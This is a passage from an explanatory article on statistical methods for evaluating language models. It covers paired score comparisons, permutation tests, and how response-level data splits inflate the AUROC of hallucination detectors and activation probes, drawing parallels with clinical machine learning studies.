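When two models answer the same prompts, an evaluator can compare them using the difference between their scores, not just their separate error bars. An unusually hard set of prompts lowers both scores, so part of its effect cancels in the difference.

Let model A have between-prompt variance σ_A² and within-prompt variance μ_A, and define σ_B² and μ_B in the same way for model B. Let r be the correlation between their true success rates across prompts. The difference on one prompt, p̂_Ai − p̂_Bi, varies for two reasons. The difference between the true success rates has variance σ_A² + σ_B² − 2rσ_Aσ_B. The sampling noise adds (μ_A + μ_B)/R, with no covariance term, because the two models' responses are independent once we know the prompt. The variance of the difference in scores is therefore

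(σ_A² + σ_B² − 2rσ_Aσ_B + (μ_A + μ_B)/R)/N.

The evaluator can compute the N differences, take their standard deviation and divide by √N, without estimating each part of the variance separately. For a bootstrap, the evaluator draws one set of prompts in each round and uses it for both models.

The table extends the uniform example to two models with equal average scores. All figures are standard errors of the difference, in percentage points, for 100 prompts.

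| Correlation r | 1 response per prompt | 10 responses | No limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7.07 | 4.47 | 4.08 |
| 0.5 | 6.45 | 3.42 | 2.89 |
| 0.9 | 5.92 | 2.24 | 1.29 |
| 1 | 5.77 | 1.83 | 0 |
| Pooled, unpaired | 7.07 | 2.24 | 0 |

The pooled standard error is too small to the extent that responses to the same prompt are correlated, and too large to the extent that the models are correlated, because it ignores both correlations. With ten responses per prompt and a correlation of 0.5 between the models, the pooled standard error of 2.24 points is about a third too small. At a correlation of 0.9 the two errors cancel, and above that the pooled standard error is too large.

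If the models have equal between-prompt variances, the errors cancel when r = 1 − 1/R, which is 0.8 with five responses per prompt and 0 with one. When r is above this threshold, ignoring repeated measurements makes a comparison of two models on the same prompts less able to detect real effects. The tidyverse documentation gives this as a general warning, but when r is below the threshold, the evaluator will instead find too many differences that aren't there.

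A mixed-effects regression can have a similar problem if it includes only a random intercept for each prompt, shared by both models. This assumes that one model's advantage is the same on every prompt. In the linear version of the example with r = 0.5 and ten responses, the standard error would be about 1.9 points instead of 3.42. The regression also needs a random effect that lets the advantage vary by prompt.

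### What the leaderboard comparisons show

Zhou and colleagues used the paired bootstrap to compare neighbouring models in their ranking and could not separate 12 of the 15 pairs. The three pairs they could separate had gaps of 6.9, 7.1 and 8.3 points, while the largest gap among the other pairs was 5.5 points. Gemini 3.1 Pro had the highest score but came first in only 57% of the resamples. The count of 12 is slightly uncertain because some pairs were close to the threshold. It rose to 13 in five of 50 repetitions with different random numbers, and was 11 or 12 when only the problems were resampled.

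An ordinary unpaired test on the pooled pass rates would have separated the same three pairs, although the researchers present this result as a consequence of using the correct intervals. The reported probabilities imply that the success rates of the models in each pair had a correlation of roughly 0.6 to 0.8, close to the 0.8 at which the two errors cancel for five runs. The ranking is unclear mainly because 99 problems are too few to resolve gaps of a few points. The pooled calculation would be more misleading with 50 runs per problem, because its standard error would shrink by a factor of more than three while the correct one would change much less.

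Comparing many models also raises the chance of a false positive. Chandrahas reanalysed the published scores of nine models on MMLU, a multiple-choice test with 14,042 questions. Nine models make 36 pairs, so the analysis used Holm's method, which requires stronger evidence as the number of comparisons grows. Three of the eight gaps between models next to each other in the ranking, of 0.8, 1.0 and 1.3 points, were not significant. Chandrahas had to use an unpaired test because the answers to individual questions weren't public. If the same questions tend to be hard for all the models, a paired test might find more of the differences significant.

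If prompts also fall into groups, such as subjects, the error bar on a comparison of two models depends on how correlated the differences between their scores are within each group. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (2026) calculated this correlation for models on MMLU-Pro, which has 12,032 questions in 14 subjects. For the third- and fourth-ranked models it was only 0.0002, but with hundreds of questions per subject, the estimated design effect was still 1.19, though the data were also compatible with no effect.

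### Why repetition helps more in comparisons

Repeated sampling reduces the variance of a single model's score only slightly when most of that variance comes from the prompts. It helps more when comparing two models, because much of the prompt variance cancels while the sampling noise of the two models adds up. In the uniform example, unlimited responses can reduce the variance of the difference between two models with a correlation of 0.9 by a factor of 21, compared with 3 for one model's score.

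Wang measured two kinds of noise across more than 100,000 pairs of models and calls them data noise, which comes from the choice of questions, and prediction noise, which comes from the sampling of answers. Prediction noise was usually larger. On MATH500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, the standard error from data noise was typically less than half that from prediction noise.

The difference was greater for two versions of a model trained from the same starting point and tested on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software problems. Data noise was about a sixth of prediction noise, so averaging 36 answers per problem would reduce the standard error to about a quarter of its value with one answer. In Wang's analysis of two such training runs, a paired comparison with one answer per problem gave an inconclusive difference of 1.7 standard errors. Averaging each problem's results over five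 consecutive checkpoints (saved versions of the model) raised this to 3.5, a clear difference.

The next table gives Wang's estimates for HumanEval, a benchmark of 164 programming problems, for models that solve about half of them.

| Method | Standard error of the difference | Smallest significant difference |
|---|---|---|
| Unpaired, one answer per problem | 6 points | 11 points |
| Unpaired, averaged answers | 4 points | 8 points |
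| Paired, one answer per problem | 4 points | 8 points |
| Paired, averaged answers | 1 to 2 points | 2 to 4 points |

For published scores based on one answer per question, Wang also offers the rule of thumb that the standard error of the difference between two models is about the same as that of one model's score, √(p(1 − p)/N). Under the two-stage model, if the two models being compared have identical success rates on every question, only sampling noise remains, and the variance of the difference is 2μ_w/N. This matches the rule when ρ is 1/2, as in the beta distribution that Wang fitted, because 2μ_w then equals p(1 − p). The rule works less well for multiple-choice tests on which models score near chance.

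With enough averaging, an evaluator can detect differences too small to matter. Wang imagines two models answering 100 true/false questions, one with a 60% chance of being correct on each question and the other with a 61% chance. Enough samples would show that the second is better on average, yet both would score 100% if each answered by majority vote over many samples.

### Tests that keep prompts whole

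With one right-or-wrong answer per prompt, the evaluator can compare two models using only the prompts where only one is right. If model A alone is right on 15 prompts and model B alone on 5, the difference is (15 − 5)/√(15 + 5), or 2.2 standard errors. This is the sign test, essentially the same as McNemar's test for paired results. Wang shows that it agrees closely with the paired bootstrap when the models' scores are similar.

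Applying it to 1,000 pairs of responses from 100 prompts would be pseudoreplication. Matching A's third response to a prompt with B's third rather than its seventh would also be arbitrary. A permutation test avoids both problems if the evaluator first averages each model's responses to each prompt. The test repeatedly keeps or reverses the sign of each prompt's difference at random, which is equivalent to swapping the models' names on some prompts, and counts how often the resulting average difference is at least as far from zero as the observed one. evalci includes this test and tries every combination of signs when there are at most 12 items.

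The test can't produce a very small p-value when a benchmark has few prompts. Five prompts have 2⁵ = 32 combinations of signs, so the two-sided p-value can't fall below 2/32, or about 6%, even if one model wins on all five. More responses to those five prompts can't make the result significant at the 5% level. With eight prompts, the smallest possible p-value is 0.8%.

For paired right-or-wrong results with one run per item, Bowyer and colleagues recommend a Bayesian interval that accounts for the correlation between the two models' results. Arawjo found that this interval gets worse beyond about 125 items, and that the Bonett–Price interval, an adjusted normal interval, has better worst-case coverage and is much faster to compute. Neither result shows which interval is best for averages of repeated responses.

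The table matches common designs to methods. Every report should also state the number of prompts, the number of responses per prompt, and whether the interval applies only to these prompts or to prompts in general.

| Design | Method | Minimum to report as well |
|---|---|---|
| One model, about 100 prompts or more, equal R | Standard error of the prompt averages, or a bootstrap over prompts | Score and 95% interval |
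| Unequal R, or a measure such as precision | Bootstrap over prompts | Range of R and how prompts are weighted |
| One model, about 15 to 100 prompts | Beta-binomial model | Prior and 95% credible interval |
| Fewer than about 15 prompts | Results for each prompt, with any interval treated as rough | Every prompt's success rate |
| Claim about these exact prompts only | Standard error √(μ_w/(NR)), with R of at least 2 | Estimate of μ_w |
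| Two models, same prompts | Standard error, bootstrap or permutation test on the prompt differences | Difference and its 95% interval |
| Many models, same prompts | The same, with a correction such as Holm's | Number of comparisons made |

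## How does a shared prompt leak information into the test set?

Leakage can occur when a researcher fits something to some of the responses and tests it on others. It can't affect a benchmark's average score, because computing the average involves no training and no test set.

Hallucination detectors are one example. Another is the activation probe, a small classifier that predicts from the numbers a model computes internally as it writes. Other researchers train predictors of whether an agent will finish a task, or adjust an AI judge's instructions until its verdicts match those of human graders. Setting the threshold above which a detector raises an alarm is also a kind of fitting, although a single number can't hold much information about individual prompts.

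Choosing a classifier's inputs counts as fitting too. Datta and Miranda Soberanis (2026) showed this in *Quantifying Methodological Inflation in Clinical Machine Learning* with blood samples from 59 people, 40 of whom had Parkinson's disease. Each sample had 22,277 measurements of gene activity. They scored classifiers by AUROC, the chance that a classifier ranks a random positive case above a random negative one (0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect). When they used all 59 people to pick the 50 measurements most closely related to the diagnosis, and only then split the data, the AUROC was 0.998. When they picked the measurements separately within each training set, it was 0.711. A researcher who tries a probe on every layer of a language model and then cross-validates the best layer on the same questions makes the same mistake, though the inflation should be smaller because there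 are far fewer layers to choose from than gene measurements.

### What recognising the prompt is worth

Suppose a classifier has to identify the correct responses in the uniform example, which has 100 prompts and ten responses to each. The classifier has learned only how often the model gets each prompt right, so it gives every response to prompt i the score p_i, whatever the response contains.

Correct responses come mostly from easy prompts, and wrong ones mostly from hard prompts. Among the correct responses, the prompt's success rate p has density 2p, and among the wrong ones it has density 2(1 − p). The probability that a random wrong response comes from a prompt with a success rate below p is therefore

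∫₀ᵖ 2(1 − q) dq = 2p − p².

The AUROC is the average of this probability over the correct responses:

∫₀¹ 2p(2p − p²) dp = 4/3 − 1/2 = 5/6.

So the classifier reaches an AUROC of 0.83 without using the answers at all.

A real classifier has to estimate the success rates from its training data. If the training set contains m responses to each prompt, and the classifier scores the remaining responses by how many of those m were correct, the AUROC is

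5/6 − 1/(3(m + 1)).

For prompts in the training set, the classifier's AUROC on held-out responses is 0.67 with one training response per prompt, 0.77 with four and 0.80 with eight. A researcher who randomly puts 80% of the responses in the training set would therefore report an AUROC of about 0.80. On prompts outside the training set, the classifier has no counts to use, so it gives every response the same score and its AUROC is 0.5.

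Repeating the random split would not reveal the problem, because the result would be about 0.80 each time. Baygin, Dogan and Tuncer (2026) warn in *Model validation in machine learning* that repetition makes the estimate more stable, but the estimate still measures performance on subjects who were also in the training data.

The value of recognising the prompt depends on how much prompts differ. If Δ is the average gap between the success rates of two randomly chosen prompts, and μ is the average success rate, the general formula for a classifier that knows every p_i is

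AUROC = 1/2 + Δ/(4μ(1 − μ)).

For the uniform distribution, Δ is 1/3, which again gives 5/6. If all prompts are equally hard, Δ is zero and recognising a prompt does not help predict the result. If the model always gets the same result on a given prompt, the AUROC is 1. Leakage can therefore inflate the AUROC most on benchmarks with a high intraclass correlation, where repeated sampling also adds the least precision.

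The classifier doesn't need to be told which prompt a response belongs to. A model's internal activations depend on the prompt as well as the response, and answers to the same question often share names and phrases. A random split of the responses also puts nearly every prompt on both sides. *LLM Hallucination Detection via Low-rank Multilinear Decomposition* gives the calculation for ten responses per question, each with a 75% chance of going into the training set. The chance that a question appears on both sides is

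1 − 0.75¹⁰ − 0.25¹⁰ = 94.4%,

and in the paper's own data the share was between 92.6% and 95.7%. Splitting by question instead produced training and test sets of almost the same size, so the sizes alone don't show which method a researcher used.

### Pooled and within-prompt AUROC

The figure of 5/6 is a pooled AUROC, which compares every correct response with every wrong one, regardless of prompt. In the uniform example, about 500 correct and 500 wrong responses make about 250,000 pairs, but only about 1,500 of these (0.6%) are pairs of responses to the same prompt. A pooled AUROC therefore measures almost nothing about whether a classifier can tell correct from wrong answers to the same question.

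Within-prompt AUROC compares only responses to the same prompt. *LLM Hallucination Detection via Low-rank Multilinear Decomposition* computes it by comparing every hallucinated response with every correct response to the same question, counting ties as half, and dividing by the total number of these pairs. A classifier that gives all responses to a prompt the same score gets 0.5, even if its pooled AUROC is 5/6.

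Within-prompt AUROC leaves out prompts whose responses are all correct or all wrong. A prompt with five correct and five wrong responses contributes 25 pairs of one correct and one wrong response, and a prompt with nine correct and one wrong contributes nine. On the coding benchmark of Zhou and colleagues, models usually passed all five runs of a problem or failed all five, so the measure would use only about a fifth of the problems.

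Medical statisticians make the same distinction. In *Assessing discriminative ability of risk models in clustered data*, van Klaveren, Steyerberg and colleagues (2014) argue that comparisons within a cluster are the most relevant when a model supports decisions within clusters, such as which patients at one medical centre to treat. A developer who wants to pick the best of ten answers to a question similarly needs a high within-prompt AUROC. A developer who sends the most doubtful of a day's answers to human checkers can use the pooled AUROC, provided it is measured on new prompts, because recognising the kinds of question the model tends to get wrong helps with that task.

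Leakage can still inflate a within-prompt AUROC if the model repeats itself. In one example from *The Detectability Gap*, the language model LLaDA answered a question about Dickens with *Bleak House* in all three runs, and was wrong each time. A detector trained on two of those responses could flag the third simply because it had learned that *Bleak House* is the wrong answer to that question. On a prompt that the model sometimes answered correctly, this memorisation would also raise the within-prompt AUROC. Another model, Dream, gave three different wrong answers to the Dickens question, so a detector would have less to memorise.

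Cross-validation on individual responses can also push the within-prompt AUROC below 0.5. Suppose a researcher holds out one response at a time, and the classifier scores it by the number of correct responses among the other nine to the same prompt. If a prompt has six correct responses, each correct one gets a score of 5 and each wrong one gets a score of 6. Each wrong response scores higher than every correct response to the same prompt, so the within-prompt AUROC is 0, while the pooled AUROC is still about 0.80.

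### The evidence from patients

Medical researchers face the same choice when they test a diagnostic program on people who each contributed many measurements. They can split the data by record, so that one person's measurements can be in both the training and test sets, or by person. *The need to approximate the use-case in clinical machine learning* (Saeb, Lonini and colleagues, 2017) illustrates the difference with an invented example in which a program diagnoses Parkinson's disease from walking speed. Two healthy people walk at 1.0 and 0.4 metres per second, and two patients walk at 0.6 and 0.2. Because one of the healthy people is slower than one of the patients, the program is right only about half the time about people it has not trained on. But if each person contributes ten measurements and the researchers split them at random, the accuracy is 100%, because a test measurement of exactly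 0.4 metres per second must come from the healthy person in the training data who walks at that speed.

They then compared the two splits on real data. Thirty people carried a smartphone while they sat, stood, lay down, walked, and went up and down stairs, which produced 10,299 records of 2.56 seconds each. A classifier predicted the activity in each record. When the researchers split the data by record, the error rate was about 2%, even with two people. When they split the data by person, the error rate was 27% with two people and fell to about 7% with thirty people and the largest training sets.

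Everyone did all six activities, so knowing who was carrying the phone would not have been enough to identify the activity. The classifier must have gained from learning how each person walks or climbs stairs. This resembles the *Bleak House* case more than the 5/6 example, because the classifier benefits from knowing what each label looks like for a particular person.

Saeb and colleagues simulated patients and healthy people to check whether splitting by person or by record estimates error more accurately. Simulation let them test each trained classifier on ten further people and measure its true error. Splitting by person gave an estimate close to the true error, while splitting by record gave one that was far too low. The gap was largest with few people and narrowed as the number grew to 32, because individuals became harder to recognise.

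They also reviewed 62 published studies that used phones or wearable sensors to make clinical predictions. Researchers split the data by record in 28 of them, and the median reported error was 5.6% in those studies, compared with 13.0% in the ones that split by person. The studies had different tasks and data, so this comparison is weaker evidence than the experiments. Other researchers cited the two groups about equally often.

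More recent studies have compared the two splits on the same data.

- Karbalaie, Abtahi and Häger (2026), in *Participant-Aware Model Validation for Repeated-Measures Data*, predicted which of 72 people recovering from knee surgery were afraid of another injury, using 623 recordings of them hopping sideways.
- Datta and Miranda Soberanis also tried to detect Parkinson's disease from 195 voice recordings of 32 people.
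- Mousavi, Karimi and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating blood pressure from the electrocardiogram*, used 124,427 heart recordings from 7,412 people.

| Study and task | People | Measure | Split by record | Split by person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Karbalaie and colleagues, extra trees (a flexible model) | 72 | Accuracy | 0.91 | 0.66 |
| Karbalaie and colleagues, logistic regression | 72 | Accuracy | 0.70 | 0.64 |
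| Datta and Miranda Soberanis, voice recordings | 32 | AUROC | 0.892 | 0.693 |
| Mousavi and colleagues, systolic blood pressure in men | 5,236 | Correlation | 0.59 | 0.29 |

The first two rows show that flexible models can gain much more from leakage than simpler ones. When the data are split by record, extra trees appears far better than logistic regression, but almost all of its lead disappears when the models are tested on new people. Even the accuracy of 0.66 may be slightly too high, because Karbalaie and colleagues used the diagnostic labels to choose their ten inputs before splitting the data.

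The last row suggests that even thousands of subjects are not enough to prevent leakage. Part of the gap between the two splits may have another cause, because Mousavi and colleagues used at most six recordings per person when they split by person but every recording when they split by record, including more than 3,600 from one person.

### Little's objection

Max Little, a mathematician who reviewed the paper by Saeb and colleagues, disagreed with its recommendation. The journal published his criticism and a reply, along with comments from a second reviewer, Gaël Varoquaux, in *Using and understanding cross-validation strategies. Perspectives on Saeb et al* (Little, Varoquaux and colleagues, 2017). Little's argument has five steps.

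1. Ordinary cross-validation assumes that the records are independent draws from a single distribution. If they are, any random split that ignores their contents leaves two independent sets with the same distribution.
2. Clustered data can satisfy this assumption. In what statisticians call a mixture model, each record first gets an identity at random and then a value from that identity's distribution. Records with the same identity resemble each other, but they don't influence each other.
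3. For such data, splitting by record creates no dependence between the training and test sets, so there is no reason to split by person.
4. Splitting by person causes a new problem, because the person held out has a different distribution from everyone else. The classifier has never seen part of the pattern it needs, so it performs worse than it should.
5. The real problem is that the classifier relies on a confound, and changing the split doesn't remove it. If all the healthy participants were younger than the patients, a classifier could diagnose people by their age and still do well on people it had not trained on.

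To support the second and fourth steps, Little used home voice recordings from people with Parkinson's disease. Successive recordings of the same person had an average correlation of only 0.06. On one of the measured features, every person's distribution differed significantly from the others. He suggested that researchers try both splits and treat a large gap between the results as a sign of a confound to find and fix.

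Varoquaux agreed that a different split can measure a confound but not fix it. In his view, whether a person's identity is a confound depends on the question. If a program will diagnose new patients, the relevant error is an average over people, and each person's data must be entirely in the training set or entirely in the test set. If it will predict the future of a patient whose history it has, the relevant error is conditional on that person, and both sets should include data from each person.

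In their reply, Saeb and colleagues said a split by record would let a program diagnose Parkinson's disease from the length of people's noses. They also pointed out that splitting by record is wrong even for predicting a known patient's future, because a random split lets the program use later records to predict earlier ones. They accepted that splitting by person is not strict enough if developers keep adjusting a program after seeing its test results.

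### Testing the objection on data

If Little's fourth step explained the whole gap between the two splits, the higher score from the record-level split would be the accurate one. Chaibub Neto, Pratap and colleagues (2019) tested this in *Detecting the impact of subject characteristics on machine learning-based diagnostic applications*. They shuffled the diagnoses between people, giving all of a person's recordings the same new label, and then split the data by record. The shuffled labels were unrelated to the disease, so a classifier could score above an AUROC of 0.5 only by recognising people.

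On voice recordings from 22 people, half of whom had Parkinson's disease, the shuffled labels gave AUROCs centred on 0.95. The AUROC with the real diagnoses was in the middle of that range, so there was little sign that the classifier had learned anything about the disease. On a finger-tapping task, the real diagnoses gave a higher AUROC than nearly all of the shuffled ones, which suggests that the classifier had learned something about the disease as well as about the people. The researchers found that splitting the data by person made classifiers perform worse than they could have, as Little predicted, but this could not explain the gap on its own. They expect that problem to shrink as studies recruit more people.

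*Identifying the signature of prospective motor control in children with autism* tested for recognition more directly by training classifiers to identify which child made a recorded movement. When the data were split by record, the classifiers identified the correct child every time.

The label-shuffling test is designed for subjects whose records all have the same label, so it must be adapted for prompts. If every prompt has the same number of responses, an evaluator could give each prompt the full set of results from another prompt, in random order. An AUROC clearly above 0.5 under a response-level split would then show that the classifier was recognising prompts. In the uniform example, with eight training responses per prompt, a classifier that recognised every prompt would again reach about 0.80.

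Datta and Miranda Soberanis analysed data from the home-recording study Little used as his example. In that study, 42 people made about 140 recordings each, and the task was to predict how severe their symptoms were. When Datta and Miranda Soberanis split the data by record, the predictions explained about 10% of the variance in severity. When they split it by person, the average error was 9.12 points, slightly worse than the 8.91 points from predicting the average severity for everyone. A more flexible model did even worse on new people. In Little's example, therefore, the record-level split gave a misleading picture of how the program would do on new patients.

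### A benchmark draws each prompt once

In Little's model, each record's identity is a new random draw. If a benchmark worked like that, the evaluator would pick a prompt at random for each response. With 1,000 responses and a million possible prompts, the chance that at least one pair of responses shared a prompt would be only about 40%. A real benchmark with 100 prompts and ten responses to each contains 4,500 pairs that share a prompt, because the evaluator draws each prompt once and then reuses it.

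Little's model could produce that many pairs if the population contained only about 100 prompts, but then every future response would also be an answer to one of those 100. His first three steps are therefore correct for a classifier that will only be used on prompts from its training set, but they don't justify a response-level split for one that will be used on new prompts.

The low correlation between successive recordings doesn't change this. It means that one recording barely helps predict how the next will differ from that person's own average, but recordings from the same person can still be correlated when the person is drawn at random. Likewise, responses to a prompt are independent only given the prompt. In the uniform example, their correlation across the population of prompts is 1/3, and a classifier exploits that correlation when it recognises the prompt.

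The fourth step's premise is true, but its conclusion is wrong. A held-out prompt that the model answers correctly 95% of the time does differ from the other 99, which average about 50%. But the next new prompt may have an equally unusual success rate. If the evaluator drew all the prompts from the same population, the average error on held-out prompts is a fair estimate of the error on new ones. The only distortion is that each classifier trains on slightly fewer prompts than the final version will. The difference depends on how many prompts the evaluator holds out at once.

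The fifth step applies to both prompts and patients. Suppose most of a benchmark's hard questions come from one exam with unusual formatting. A detector could learn to associate that formatting with wrong answers and do well on held-out questions from the same benchmark, but fail on questions from elsewhere.

### Matching the split to the intended use

*Cross-Validation for Correlated Data* (2019) proves that cross-validation is unbiased when the test set is related to the training set in the same way as the cases to be predicted later. One of its examples is predicting new observations that belong to clusters already in the training data. *Cross Validation for Correlated Data in Regression and Classification Models* (2025) extends the approach to classifiers and treats future observations of known entities separately from observations of new entities.

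A response-level split is correct when the prompts will stay the same and only the responses will be new. For example, a company might run the same 500 test prompts on its model every night and use a detector to flag failures for engineers to check. If the detector has trained on earlier responses to those prompts, it should be tested on new responses to them. Holding out whole prompts would make the detector look worse than it will be in use.

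With patients, the test records should also come later than the training records, because people change over time. For a frozen model, a random split is enough. But if the company updates its model every week, the detector should be trained on responses from earlier versions and tested on responses from a later one.

Even when a response-level split is right, it helps to compare the detector with a list of the model's past failure rate on each prompt. In the uniform example, a list based on eight earlier responses per prompt has an AUROC of about 0.80. A detector with the same AUROC would be no better than the list at ranking responses from different prompts.

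Many classifiers will receive both prompts from the training set and new ones. Suppose 30% of the prompts users send are in the training set, and a classifier has learned the exact success rate of each of those prompts but nothing else. In the uniform example, if it predicts the more common result for each training prompt, it will be right 75% of the time on those prompts but only 50% of the time on new ones. Its overall accuracy will be 0.3 × 75% + 0.7 × 50%, or 57.5%. A response-level split would give 75% and a prompt-level split 50%, so the researcher should measure both and weight them by how often each kind of prompt is likely to appear.

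## How much does the leak inflate results for classifiers of model output?

A response-level split overstates how well a classifier will do on new prompts. The most direct measurement of this error comes from *LLM Hallucination Detection via Low-rank Multilinear Decomposition*, which tested three hallucination detectors under response-level and prompt-level splits, with the same answers, labels, inputs and training procedure. The response-level split raised the pooled AUROC in all 24 comparisons, by between 0.008 and 0.133.

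### Three detectors under both splits

The researchers used two openly available language models, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and LLaMA-3.1-8B, and four question sets, NQ-Open (3,610 questions), TruthfulQA (817), TriviaQA (9,960) and TyDiQA-GP (440, each with a passage that contains the answer). Each model gave ten short answers to every question. They counted an answer as correct if it was similar enough to a reference answer, and as a hallucination otherwise.

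All three detectors take the model's internal activations as input. HARP passes selected directions of the final layer's activations to a small neural network. ACT-ViT feeds a compressed grid of activations, arranged by layer and token, to a small transformer. LOTUS, the paper's own method, condenses the activations from nine middle layers into 896 numbers and gives them to a random forest, which averages the predictions of 200 decision trees.

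Only questions that the model answered correctly at least once were eligible for training. For the prompt-level split, the researchers put 75% of these questions in the training set, with all their answers. For the response-level split, they assigned each answer individually, so about 94% of the eligible questions had answers on both sides of the split. The table shows the average pooled AUROC over five random splits of each kind.

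| Model and questions | HARP, by prompt | HARP, by response | LOTUS, by prompt | LOTUS, by response | ACT-ViT, by prompt | ACT-ViT, by response |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, NQ-Open | 0.677 | 0.810 | 0.793 | 0.911 | 0.791 | 0.829 |
| Qwen, TruthfulQA | 0.775 | 0.852 | 0.878 | 0.940 | 0.854 | 0.876 |
| Qwen, TriviaQA | 0.888 | 0.925 | 0.917 | 0.941 | 0.928 | 0.936 |
| Qwen, TyDiQA-GP | 0.799 | 0.918 | 0.879 | 0.947 | 0.828 | 0.868 |
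| LLaMA, NQ-Open | 0.806 | 0.866 | 0.854 | 0.920 | 0.830 | 0.874 |
| LLaMA, TruthfulQA | 0.796 | 0.848 | 0.892 | 0.944 | 0.891 | 0.907 |
| LLaMA, TriviaQA | 0.825 | 0.881 | 0.847 | 0.895 | 0.878 | 0.897 |
| LLaMA, TyDiQA-GP | 0.750 | 0.857 | 0.825 | 0.901 | 0.794 | 0.847 |

The average gain was 0.080 for HARP, 0.064 for LOTUS and 0.030 for ACT-ViT. Because the detectors gained different amounts, the choice of split changed their ranking in three of the eight rows. On TyDiQA-GP, HARP ranked last with both models when whole questions were held out, but second under the response-level split. On TriviaQA with Qwen, LOTUS ranked above ACT-ViT for first place only under the response-level split.

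The gaps between classifiers could change a lot even where their ranking stayed the same. With Qwen on NQ-Open, LOTUS leads ACT-ViT by 0.002 on new questions, effectively a tie, but by 0.082 under the response-level split. A developer who saw only the second result would think LOTUS was clearly better.

The response-level results also look more stable, with a smaller standard deviation over the five runs in 20 of the 24 comparisons. For LOTUS with Qwen on NQ-Open, it was 0.010, compared with 0.052 under the prompt-level split. Each prompt-level split tests the detector on a different quarter of the eligible questions, whereas nearly all the eligible questions appear in every response-level test set. The response-level standard deviation therefore leaves out much of the uncertainty from the choice of questions.

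This matters for published scores because HARP's released code splits the data by response and, according to the researchers, ACT-ViT does something similar. HARP's published AUROC for Qwen on NQ-Open is 0.840. The researchers got 0.810 when they ran the released code on their own answers, and 0.677 when they held out whole questions. Readers can't correct other published scores by subtracting a fixed amount, since the leak raised HARP's AUROC by about 0.04 to 0.13, depending on the model and the questions.

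### Why the gains may differ elsewhere

The researchers probably made the leak larger on NQ-Open by keeping questions that the model never answered correctly out of training and putting all the answers to them in the test set. Qwen had 360 eligible questions on NQ-Open and 3,250 that it never got right, so about 98% of the wrong answers in the test set come from questions the detector never trained on. This appears to hold for both splits, because their test sets are almost the same size.

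Under the response-level split, nearly all correct test answers therefore come from familiar questions, which also appear in the training set, and nearly all wrong ones come from unfamiliar questions. A detector that has memorized which training questions the model usually gets right can rank answers to those questions above answers to unfamiliar ones. Suppose the success rates on eligible questions were uniformly distributed, and the detector scored familiar answers by their question's success rate and unfamiliar answers by the average rate, 0.5. Three quarters of the correct answers would come from questions with a success rate above 0.5, so memorization alone would give an AUROC of about 0.75. An experiment in which any question could appear in the training set would not have this extra source of leakage.

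The ten answers to each question also come from a single beam search. If they resemble each other more than separate draws would, a detector can more easily match a test answer to the training answers for the same question. However, a beam search usually returns ten different texts, while separate draws of a short factual answer can be identical, so the leak could be smaller or larger with ordinary sampling. The figures in the table are evidence that the leak can be large, but not an estimate of its size in other evaluations.

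### What remains within a prompt

For two of the question sets, the researchers also report within-prompt AUROC with whole questions held out. This metric compares only answers to the same question.

| Model and questions | HARP | LOTUS | ACT-ViT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, TruthfulQA | 0.678 | 0.821 | 0.785 |
| Qwen, TyDiQA-GP | 0.827 | 0.881 | 0.819 |
| LLaMA, TruthfulQA | 0.678 | 0.827 | 0.835 |
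| LLaMA, TyDiQA-GP | 0.759 | 0.813 | 0.805 |

All three detectors can tell correct from wrong answers to a question they have not trained on. HARP's within-prompt AUROC on TruthfulQA is about 0.10 to 0.12 lower than its pooled AUROC, so part of its pooled score there came from telling questions apart. On TyDiQA-GP the two measures are close. The within-prompt estimates are noisier than the pooled ones because each test set contained only about 900 to 2,100 usable pairs of answers. The paper does not report within-prompt AUROC under the response-level split, so it doesn't show how much the leak would raise that measure.

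A detector can also beat a simple baseline within prompts while only matching it overall. In *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models*, Kirin (2026) tested whether a probe could predict a model's success from the first 48 tokens of its reasoning, before it had stated an answer. The model, Ouro-RLTT, runs its layers four times for every token. It attempted 1,164 logic questions four times each, and Kirin kept all the answers to a question on the same side of the split.

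The probe had a pooled AUROC of 0.683. A baseline that used the model's confidence in its tokens and simple facts about the question, such as the length of the proof it required, had 0.681. But when Kirin compared a correct and an incorrect answer to the same question, the probe scored the correct one higher in 74% of 73 held-out pairs (95% interval 64% to 83%), and the baseline in only 52%. Neither leakage nor differences in difficulty can explain the probe's result, because it was not trained on any of these questions and both answers in a pair respond to the same question.

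The 73 pairs come from only 43 questions, and the finding may be specific to that task and model. The probe scored the correct answer higher in 53% of 253 pairs on grade-school mathematics problems, and in 57% of 102 pairs with a related model on the logic questions. Both results are compatible with chance. A simple classifier given the text of the same 48 tokens did as well as the probe on the original 73 pairs, so the information was available in the text as well as in the model's activations.

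### A leak between paired replies

Leakage can also push a score below chance. *Reading Human Preference from Looped Transformer Internal States* (Kirin, 2026) corrects an earlier version of the paper in which this happened. Kirin trained small probes on a language model's activations to predict which of two replies to the same conversation a person had marked as better.

One probe took as input the difference between the activations for the two replies. The earlier version made two rows from each pair, the difference and its negative, with opposite labels, and then split the rows at random between training and test data. The probe had no constant term, so reversing the sign of its input always reversed its prediction. If it had learned the right label for one row, it also got the other right. Keeping both rows of every pair on the same side of the split, along with some other corrections,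 lowered the reported accuracy from 84.5% to 61.5%.

Another probe classified one reply at a time. In the earlier version, 74% of test replies had their partner in the training set, from the same conversation but with the opposite label. A probe that matched a test reply to its conversation therefore tended to give it the wrong label. The probe's accuracy was 21.75%, far below the 50% expected from guessing, and rose to 54.9% after the correction.

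Kirin first took the difference between the two probes as evidence that the model represents preference mainly as a comparison between replies rather than as a property of each reply. When both corrected probes ranked the same pairs, their accuracies were 61.5% and 60.8%, a difference compatible with chance. The leak had therefore inflated the score and also produced a false finding about how the model works.

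The change in the split probably accounts for most of the fall from 84.5% to 61.5%, but Kirin also used a larger test set and changed how the software shortened long conversations. The earlier paper's most striking result, 95.2% accuracy for a more complex classifier, fell to 64.7% because that classifier had learned to favour whichever reply came first, and the original test always put the preferred reply first.

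A smaller overlap had a smaller effect in Kirin's work on predicting success. One probe ranked candidate answers to a question and picked one of the best answers 66.9% of the time. Kirin then found that the identifiers of 195 mathematics items appeared on both sides of the split. Without those items, the figure fell to 62.7%. Removing them also changed the set of test questions, so the 4.2-percentage-point drop is only a rough measure of the leak.

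### What determines the size of the leak

Recognising prompts raises a classifier's pooled AUROC more when the intraclass correlation ρ is high. The table shows the pooled AUROC of a classifier that scores each sample using only its prompt's success rate, assuming the success rates follow a beta distribution with a mean of 50%.

| ρ | AUROC from recognising the prompt |
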